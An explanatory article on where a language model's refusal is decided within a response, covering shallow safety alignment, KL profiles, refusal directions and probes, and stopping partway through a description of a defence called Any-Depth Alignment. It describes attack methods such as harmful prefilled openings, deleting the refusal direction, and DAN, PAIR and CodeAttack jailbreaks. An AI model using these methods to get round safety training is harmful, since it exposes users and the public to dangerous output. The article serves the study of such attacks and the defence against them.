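# Where in a response a language model's alignment is decided, and what position-aware training changes

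## What does it mean for a decision to happen at a place in a response?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes its response one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the user's prompt and the part of the response already written, called the prefix. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the response and repeats the process.

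Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this later training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. Since then, researchers have tried to explain the pattern and to train models with methods that treat early and late tokens differently.

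All of this work assumes that something in a response gets decided at a particular place. "Decided at the third token" can mean at least four things, and these meanings don't always refer to the same token. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics.

### From tokens to whole responses

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. The probability of a whole response is then a product:

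$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.95, then "cannot" 0.80 after "I", then "help" 0.90 after "I cannot", the probability that its response starts with "I cannot help" is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per position, and position-aware training acts on those terms.

The first factor can put most of its probability on one token. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports first-token probabilities for Llama-3 8B Instruct, an aligned model from Meta. On harmful requests, the token "I", which usually starts a refusal, had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely token was "Here", at 0.26.

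### Three ways to align a model, and where a position weight fits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In ordinary SFT every $w_t$ equals 1. Setting $w_1$ to 5 would make a mistake on the first token cost five times as much.

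Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes a detour. People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns from their choices to give any response a score $r(x,y)$, and the language model then trains to earn high scores without straying far from a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of straying is the KL divergence, which the next part of this section works through by hand. The loss is

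$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] + \sum_t \beta_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

where the averages run over responses that the model in training writes itself. The standard version has a single $\beta$ for all positions. The score comes once, for the complete response, so nothing in it marks which token earned the praise or blame. The penalty, though, splits cleanly by position, and a larger $\beta_t$ holds the model closer to its reference at that point. Qi and colleagues use a separate $\beta_t$ for each position in a fine-tuning loss that they also derive from an objective of this kind.

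Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and learns straight from pairs, a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})} \right)$$

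Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is applied to the sums over tokens, so the DPO loss does not split into separate token losses. The loss depends only on the totals for the two responses, and a large enough gap at one token can make it small. Its gradient (the direction in which training nudges the parameters) does split into token-level terms, as *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out. A position weight multiplies each logarithm. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that the weight shrinks along the response.

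### KL divergence by hand

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Take a vocabulary of just two tokens, "I" and "Sure". At the first position of its response to some harmful request, an aligned model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and its base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

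$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.30} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} \approx 1.095 - 0.132 \approx 0.96$$

If the two models had instead given "I" probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, the result would have been about 0.0008. The result also depends on the order of the models, and with the base model first, the original numbers give 1.50.

Doing this at every position and averaging over many examples gives a KL profile, a curve of how much two models differ at token 1, token 2 and so on. *SAVeR²* (2026), a recent safety-training method, uses such a curve to measure alignment depth. The curve depends on which prefixes the models are given. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, a version stripped of its safety training. Their curve therefore shows how the two models differ when a harmful answer is already under way, not how they differ over the aligned model's own refusals.

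### Four meanings of "decided here"

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the four meanings differ. Someone asks an aligned model how to pick a neighbour's lock, and it replies, "I cannot help with that. Picking a lock is a crime." At position 1, the base and aligned models have the probabilities from the KL example, and a response that starts with "Sure" always turns out harmful. After "I", the base model writes "cannot" with probability 0.70 and "can" with probability 0.30, while the aligned model's probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. A response that starts with "I can" goes on to give instructions, and one that starts with "I cannot" is a refusal. From position 3 on, the two models assign the same probabilities.

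| Position | Token | KL, aligned from base | Chance of a harmful answer once this token is in place | The same chance if someone else changes the text here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (end of the prompt) | – | 0.24 | – |
| 1 | I | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.00 (with "Sure") |
| 2 | cannot | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 (with "can") |
| 7 | Picking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 (with "To pick it, you") |

In one sense, a decision happens at the position where training changed the model most. That is position 1, by a wide margin. Lyu and colleagues also compare the aligned model with the base model in their formal definition of shallow alignment. An alignment is shallow if the aligned model matches the training data over an early stretch of the response and, past some later point, is practically indistinguishable from the base model.

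However, a KL profile measures any change in the model's token probabilities, whether or not the change is useful. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that training aimed at early tokens can also shift the probabilities of late ones, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. Such a shift raises KL late in a response without making the model more likely to refuse there, so high KL at late tokens doesn't prove that the model is safe at those positions.

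"Decided here" can also mean that the outcome becomes predictable. Young defines the expected harm after $t$ tokens as

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\,]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the model might continue. In the toy response it goes from 0.24 before anything is on the page to 0.20 after "I", and then to zero after "cannot". Young also defines a position's harm information, the average squared jump in $h_t$ when that token arrives. Over all the responses the toy model might write, this comes to 0.030 for position 1 and 0.152 for position 2. So the second token settles five-sixths of the uncertainty about harm, although training barely touched it. After position 2 nothing the model goes on to write changes the verdict, which makes position 2 what Young calls the harm horizon.

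In a third sense, a decision happens at a place if changing the text there changes the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5 and ordinary questions rather than harmful requests. For each question, they took one response, replaced each token in turn with every alternative that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each replacement. In a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34. There the response named Mia Sara instead, and the distribution of final answers collapsed onto that wrong name. With "Robin" at the same spot, the final answers were completely different.

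In that example, the place where the answer becomes predictable is also the place where a swap matters. The two places differ when the new text is something the model would hardly ever write itself. Lyu and colleagues insert a short harmful span into the middle of a refusal and let the model continue, often into a harmful answer. Row 7 of the table is a similar case. The harm horizon is five tokens earlier, yet inserting four words still leads the model to give the instructions 60% of the time. This is possible because expected harm averages over what the model is likely to write, while an attacker can insert unlikely text. A claim that changing a token changes the outcome therefore needs to specify which changes count.

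In the last meaning, a decision happens where the model's internal state already encodes the verdict. As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a property in the activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from them. Suppose a probe at the last token of the lock-picking prompt separates harmful from harmless requests 99% of the time. That wouldn't show that the decision falls at position 0, before the response exists. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) come close to placing it there in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, when they write that chat models which don't reason in text first must decide whether to refuse before the first token. In one sense that has to be right, since the model has finished computing its first-token probabilities by then. But its state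 at that point fixes only how likely each response is, and sampling determines which one it gives. The toy model's state at position 0 is the same every time, yet 24% of its answers are harmful.

Another difficulty with probes is that high accuracy shows only that information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by anything downstream. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give deceptive True/False answers about factual statements, took an existing probe for truth, and split the activations into thousands of component features. Then they deleted small groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Deleting features that mattered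 to both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

A probe can also miss tokens that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some tokens' activations changes the model's answer even though a probe recovers little about the count from those tokens.

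It also matters whether the activations encode harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent the two separately. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that during some successful attacks, a signal for harmful content appears in the activations while the model is writing the harmful answer, but the model continues writing it.

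### Alignment one token deep

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows how little a safe-looking model may have learned. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Suppose safety training leaves the model with

$$\pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 1$$

The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model will never produce $h$ on its own, and a safety test that just sends it the request will find nothing wrong. But the model has learned to avoid only the first token. If someone inserts that token by hand, the rest of $h$ follows with certainty. The usual losses don't correct this. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so it never penalizes $h$. DPO uses the probability of the whole rejected response, which one impossible token already makes as low as it can go.

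No real model fits this case exactly. Any request also has many possible harmful answers, which open in different ways ("Sure", "Here", "Step"), and a model would have to block every opening to prevent them all this way. The case matters because a single token with zero probability is enough to give the whole response zero probability.

Qi and colleagues set a stricter standard, deep alignment, which requires $\pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\leq k})$, the probability that the model finishes the harmful answer after its first $k$ tokens, to stay low for every $k$, or at least for $k$ well into the response. To check for it, a tester has to write a harmful prefix, a beginning that already complies with the request, and see whether the model stops complying.

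## Are refusals decided in the first few tokens?

Qi and colleagues argue that refusals are decided in the first few tokens, based on four experiments with small open models. They tested base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that end in a harmful response.

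### Stock openings

Each aligned model tends to open its refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

That alone doesn't show that the opening words decide anything. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate on these requests was 0%, so anyone could have predicted the outcome from the prompt. If "decided" means "became predictable", the outcome was decided before the first token.

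To find out whether the words themselves matter, Qi and colleagues placed the same openings at the start of the base models' responses. The base models have no safety training, and left alone they answered most of the harmful requests. These are their harmful-response rates:

| Opening placed at the start | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
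| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

So five words achieve most of the reduction in harm that safety training does, at least on this benchmark. This is good evidence that refusals are decided at the start, in the sense that changing the text there changes the outcome. It also shows how predictable the outcome becomes once a model has written "I cannot" itself, because a language model continues inserted words exactly as it would continue its own. For the Llama base model, expected harm falls from 0.69 at the end of the prompt to 0.16 after "I cannot" and 0.05 after "I cannot fulfill".

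In the introduction to their 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues write that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one, which slightly overstates the results in the table. The claim is nearly right for Gemma, where the base model's rate is 2.7% and the aligned model's is 2.1%. For Llama, the base model's rate is 5.4%, or about 18 of the 330 requests, and the aligned model's is zero.

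A refusal opening also settles only what the model does if nobody interferes, as the harmful insertions by Lyu and colleagues show.

The base-model experiment shows that safety training could make a model look safe by changing only its first few tokens, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The experiment doesn't show that real safety training relies on this shortcut.

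### Harmful openings

If training did take the shortcut, an aligned model should lose most of its safety once its response starts with harmful text. Qi and colleagues tested this with prefixes of different lengths, taken from harmful answers to the same 330 requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate rose from near zero to 42.1% after 5 harmful tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

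About three-quarters of the rise came with the first five tokens, and doubling the prefix from 20 to 40 tokens added almost nothing. As with the base models, these numbers describe what happens when someone changes the text. They don't describe the aligned model's ordinary behaviour, because it would hardly ever write these openings itself.

The rates of harmful responses also fall well short of the 100% expected in the extreme case where alignment is only one token deep. When Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses started with 40 harmful tokens, GPT-4 still judged 43% of them not harmful. This is probably partly because safety training still has some effect after a harmful prefix. Some of these responses may also be harmless only because a small model failed to produce anything useful, since the base model, with no safety training and no prefix, also gave no harmful answer to 31% of the requests.

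### How much the KL profile can show

Qi and colleagues used their KL profile to measure what training changed in the model, which neither set of inserted openings measures. They averaged the profile over one harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Refusals are therefore decided in the first few tokens in the sense that training changed the model most there.

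One reason to be careful with this result is that position 1 isn't comparable with the others. At position 1 the response is still empty, so the aligned model can refuse while the base model complies. At every later position, both models are continuing a harmful answer that has already begun. A low KL there is a safety problem because it means the aligned model continues the answer much as its base model would. A low KL on a refusal would not be a problem, because base models continue refusals well even without alignment training.

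A more mundane explanation for the falling curve is that later tokens are easier for any model to predict. Lyu and colleagues measured this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. On both kinds of text, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5. When two models both give the same next token a very high probability, the KL divergence between them is tiny, so it could fall at later positions for any two related models, whatever the second one had learned.

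However, even where the next word is predictable, KL rises if the aligned model is much more likely than the base model to stop. If the base model gives a 0.1% chance to a token that would break off the harmful answer, and the aligned model gives that token 13%, this difference alone brings KL to about 0.51. KL on the later tokens of the same answers was also much higher after Qi and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to stop by fine-tuning it on examples of recovery from a harmful beginning. The original model's low KL on later tokens is therefore evidence that it seldom breaks off a harmful answer partway through.

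A late KL well above zero is harder to interpret. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* and got about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. By the arithmetic above, 0.5 could mean a 13% chance of breaking off at each token, and so a 94% chance of stopping within 20 tokens, or it could mean that the aligned model punctuates differently.

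Punctuation looks like the better guess. Bach and colleagues also listed the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent ones were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, with little that was openly harmful. On harmful requests they counted 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 from about position 15 on. On harmless requests the count fell too, from 30 to 25. (For this comparison they paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned model, so part of the gap may just be a difference between versions.)

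*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) studies how much of alignment a very simple change to a base model can reproduce, covering maths and truthfulness as well as safety. It likewise reports that KL between the base and aligned models was highest over roughly the first ten tokens, across 100 test samples. Adding a single linear layer to the base model removed nearly all of that early difference. It removed less of the difference at later positions, which was smaller but apparently harder to imitate. High early KL therefore comes at least partly from turning a base model into an assistant, so a KL profile on harmful requests mixes that general change with whatever is specific to refusing.

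One way to separate the two is to compare the aligned model with an unaligned model that also delays its answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes an aligned model that first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that marks its decision. This model differs sharply from the base model from the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. It differs most from an unaligned counterpart that also delays its answer around the decision token, and after that the two models converge. So in ordinary chat models the difference peaks at position 1 because they commit to refusing or complying there, not because of the position itself.

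None of these experiments examined the models' activations, so they do not show whether the decision to refuse or comply is already present in the model before it writes anything.

### The first token of a refusal in newer models

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) examines how models released after Llama-2 (2023) and the Gemma version (2024) begin their refusals. Gu, Wang and colleagues first posted the paper in May 2025 and have since added newer models. They collected 72 refusals from each model, two for each of 36 harmful requests, and counted the first tokens. Every refusal by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I", as did 87.5% of those by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rest of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals began with "As" or "It".

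Gu and colleagues conclude that advanced models compress "complex safety decisions into a single deterministic initial token", but their count can't support that. They kept asking until GPT-4 confirmed that each response was a refusal, so they measured how often refusals begin with "I". They didn't measure how often responses that begin with "I" are refusals, and many helpful answers begin that way too.

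Gu and colleagues tested cause more directly by drawing the first token of each response from the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, then letting the model write the rest. In one test of 50 disguised harmful requests, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, failed to refuse 88% without intervention and 6% with a refusal token. When they forced the neutral word "Hi" instead, as a control, it failed to refuse 46%. So about half of the improvement came from replacing the token the model would have started with, and the other half required a token from its own refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 18% without intervention, 18% with "Hi", and none with a refusal token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still failed to refuse 34% with a refusal token, down from 78% without intervention.

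The forced token's effect depends on the request, so it isn't strong evidence that refusals are decided at the first token. On 250 safe requests from XSTest, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful, the token raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from 12.0% to 20.8%. The other three models that Gu and colleagues tested refused at most two percentage points more often than they did without it. On school maths problems, accuracy stayed the same for three of the four models.

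The model's response after "I" therefore still depends on what the user asked. The next few tokens constrain it far more. When Gu and colleagues fixed only the first token of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, its usefulness score on ordinary requests dropped by about 1.5%. The score dropped by 11% with the first two tokens fixed and by 23.5% with the first four, while safety barely improved. This matches the lock-picking example, where training changed "I" the most but the token after it determined the outcome.

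An agreeable opening doesn't always lead to a harmful answer either. Gu and colleagues quote a response in which Llama-2-7B-Chat offers to help and then declines in the next sentence. The response comes from a test of 20 requests designed to produce agreeable openings after the forced "I". None of the four models gave a harmful answer in this test, though it was tailored to Llama-2 and so was easier for the other three. The Llama-2 response is still a counterexample to the idea that the first few tokens determine everything that follows.

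### Newer models after a harmful beginning

Such counterexamples become rare when the opening is longer and already contains part of the harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies with harmful prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens and searched the 50 tokens after each prefix for typical refusal phrases.

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, a harmful prefix of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, the open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Longer prefixes nearly eliminated refusals. With a prefix of 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the set.

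Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the strongest candidate for an exception. Zhang and colleagues describe it as deeply aligned, but it refused fewer than a quarter of AdvBench requests after a prefix of 100 tokens. With longer prefixes, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% on all four sets of requests. In the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined, a classifier could still detect the harm from the activations even as refusals fell.

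A refusal rate below 10% doesn't mean that more than 90% of the responses were harmful. A model that doesn't refuse within 50 tokens may refuse later, decline in words that the search misses, or continue with something too vague to be useful.

But newer models don't look better when judged by how often they give harmful answers. Bach and colleagues gave four aligned models a full harmful opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest, produced harmful responses in 23.0% of cases, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B. These are all small open models, so the ranking may not carry over to the largest systems. But the results do mean that the original diagnosis wasn't a quirk of Llama-2, which if anything made the problem look milder than it is in the newer models.

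Length also mattered here. With only four harmful tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate was 47.5%, about half its rate with the full opening, so the first four tokens had a large effect but didn't decide the outcome. Since this is the aligned version of the model whose late KL was about 0.5, that KL can't come mainly from a steady tendency to break off the response.

When a response starts badly, bringing up safety later can do little to help. Bach and colleagues found that 145 of Qwen3-8B's 384 responses explicitly deliberated about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the deliberation came after the harmful content.

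All of these tests use prefixes that the model didn't write, and some models can detect this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted, detected foreign prefixes that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often returned towards their usual behaviour without mentioning that the text was foreign. This depended mainly on whether the prefix conflicted with their preferences, while a mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged it.

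This makes models harder to compare. A model that refuses because it has detected text it didn't write might not refuse after making a mistake itself, so prefix tests can make it look safer than it is. But this effect can hardly explain Claude Sonnet 4's low refusal rates, because returning to its usual behaviour would have produced more refusals.

Much less public evidence exists for later Claude models. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but is slightly more susceptible to pre-written openings. A new version can evidently get better at resisting ordinary harmful requests while getting worse at resisting harmful openings.

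Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a pre-written start of a response, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a toolkit for building AI agents. Outside researchers can therefore no longer use this method to check whether the first few tokens decide a refusal in these models, and attackers can no longer use it either, though it was their most direct one. It remains possible with open models such as gpt-oss, because whoever runs the model controls how its responses begin.

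## Does the model judge a request before it writes, and does it go on judging?

The experiments so far changed the text of a response and measured the resulting output. To find out whether a model has judged a request before it writes, researchers examine its activations. In the open models studied, the activations usually distinguish harmful from harmless requests before the response begins, and harmful from harmless answers while the model is writing. However, this signal doesn't reliably lead to a refusal.

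### Probes and directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a trained weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

A simpler way to get the weights is the difference of means. Researchers record the activations at one layer and one token, average them over harmful requests that the model refuses ($\bar h_+$) and over harmless requests that it answers ($\bar h_-$), and subtract:

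$$v = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert}$$

The result $v$ is a refusal direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the refused requests average (4, 1) and the answered ones average (1, 5), the difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, −0.8). The reading for any activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which is 1.6 for the average refused request and −3.4 for the average answered one. A new request at (3, 2) has a reading of 0.2, which is closer to the refused average.

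Researchers can also use a direction to edit activations. Subtracting $(h \cdot v)\,v$ sets the reading to zero. In the example, this moves both averages to (3.04, 2.28), so the later layers receive the same input for the average refused request and the average answered one. Adding a multiple of $v$, which researchers call steering, raises the reading.

Chua and colleagues recount that interpretability researchers showed in 2024 that deleting the refusal direction stops aligned models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. These edits are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they change what the model does. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the deletion on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's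 score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the question is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them has much the same effect, and the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

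### Two tokens before the response begins

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, a set of special tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model reads these tokens after the request and before it writes anything. Researchers therefore have two natural places to look for a judgment of the request, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. By either point, the model has read the whole request.

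*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the observation that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the request. This may be partly because the prompt no longer looks like the ones in safety training, but it suggested that something relevant to refusal happens between the end of the request and the start of the response.

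To find out what, they looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes clustered with those for other requests of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they clustered with those for requests that had the same outcome. For example, the activations for a harmful request that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for other answered requests at the second.

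Each place gives its own direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2 the cosine between them is only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Steering along either one makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should produce different answers. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

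Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer to a request about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No". This may not show a change of judgement, because "No" is also a word of refusal. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly triggering refusal tokens. If so, the refusal direction is the internal counterpart of the stock openings that Qi and colleagues counted.

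In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that models represent the decision to answer and the judgement that a request is safe as nearly perpendicular directions. However, the separation varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closest around layer 12 and then diverged, with the widest gap in layers 20 to 28. The claim that models encode the two separately therefore applies to the late layers.

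Raw readings along the harmfulness direction can also mislead, because the last token of a request varies, from a question mark to a noun, and its identity affects the activation there. The last template token, by contrast, is always the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained the readings along this direction in 71 of 75 training runs. After a correction for that token, models trained on the same recipe still largely agreed on which requests read as harmful, with an average correlation of 0.74, so the direction does carry something beyond how a request ends.

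The harm signal also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They used the signal as a filter called Latent Guard. On harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, the filter reached 75% accuracy in the Qwen2 model, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta built to filter harmful requests.

### A narrow switch at the end of the template

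Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest why so much depends on the template. He measured how many independent ways the activations vary at each position, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ axes, the ratio equals $k$. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four open models at the template token where the model commits to a reply. It was above 33 on the content of the text in the three models for which he gives a comparison. Anything the model has computed about a request can therefore affect the decision at that token only through a small number of dimensions.

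Safety training seems to create the refusal direction almost from scratch. In OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the aligned model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the base model's corresponding direction. By contrast, the activations that represent moral content had stabilized by the end of pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees without replacing them.

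To see what the switch responds to, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the moral representation from one request into the other. As he copied more of it, the model's moral judgements shifted further, but its refusals stopped changing once they reached the effect of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral representation. This causal result covers only OLMo-3. In a smaller check, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals drew on broader moral content, so the link between understanding and refusing isn't narrow in every aligned model.

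### Signals of harm during a harmful answer

If the switch sits at the end of the template, a model may continue to represent harm after that point without refusing. Chua and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed new directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of responses. For harmfulness, they compared harmful answers with harmless ones. For refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers, which they obtained from the aligned model by deleting its refusal direction. In the late layers, both new directions pointed much the same way as their counterparts from the prompt.

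They then took readings from successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training. The three kinds they tested left different traces before the response began:

| Attack | How it disguises the request | Harmfulness reading before the response | Refusal reading before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | gives the model a persona without rules | high | low |
| PAIR | rewrites the request until it works | low | high |
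| CodeAttack | hides the request in a coding task | low | low |

Once the model was writing, both readings rose strongly for DAN and PAIR, to about the level of ordinary harmful answers, but only moderately for CodeAttack. So even when a rewritten request had passed as harmless, the harm showed up in the activations as the model wrote the answer.

Chua and colleagues took each of these response readings at the token where the attack's signal peaked, so the readings show that the signal appears at some point but not how long it lasts.

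In the PAIR row, the refusal reading was high before the response began, but the model complied anyway, which doesn't fit a simple account of refusal. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal during the response "comes too late" to change a course that the prompt has already set. That would explain DAN better than PAIR, where the signal was present from the beginning.

### Putting the assistant header back

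Zhang and colleagues followed the harm signal much further into the response to develop Any-Depth Alignment, a defence that works while the model is running, without changing its weights. They collected about 20,000 harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones, cut each response at 500 tokens and recorded activations every 25 tokens, which gave them 600,000 examples for training a probe.

At each stop they read the activations on the last token of the response so far. They also temporarily inserted the assistant header (the template tokens that normally come between the user's message and the response) and read the activations on one of its tokens.

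Right after the prompt, the two kinds of conversation overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations. Deeper into the response, they separated cleanly on the inserted header but became harder to tell apart on the last written token. Such plots can hide a separation that exists in the full activations, but probes on the full activations were also consistently less accurate on the last written token than on the header, where their accuracy was above 99.5% across model families.

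The signal grows with depth, as expected, because there is more harm to detect after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. More surprisingly, the last written token shows the signal much less clearly, even though it follows the same text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training, which usually places a refusal directly after the header, so the model learns to gather evidence of harm there. Consistent with this, a single role token such as "assistant" worked about as well as the full header, and a line break worked much worse.

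They also tracked a handful of refusal-related features in Gemma-2 through one harmful response. The features were almost silent during the response and jumped when the header reappeared. (The tool that extracts these features came from the base version of Gemma-2, so this is only supporting evidence.)

The defence comes in two versions. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call rethinking, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the response so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response.

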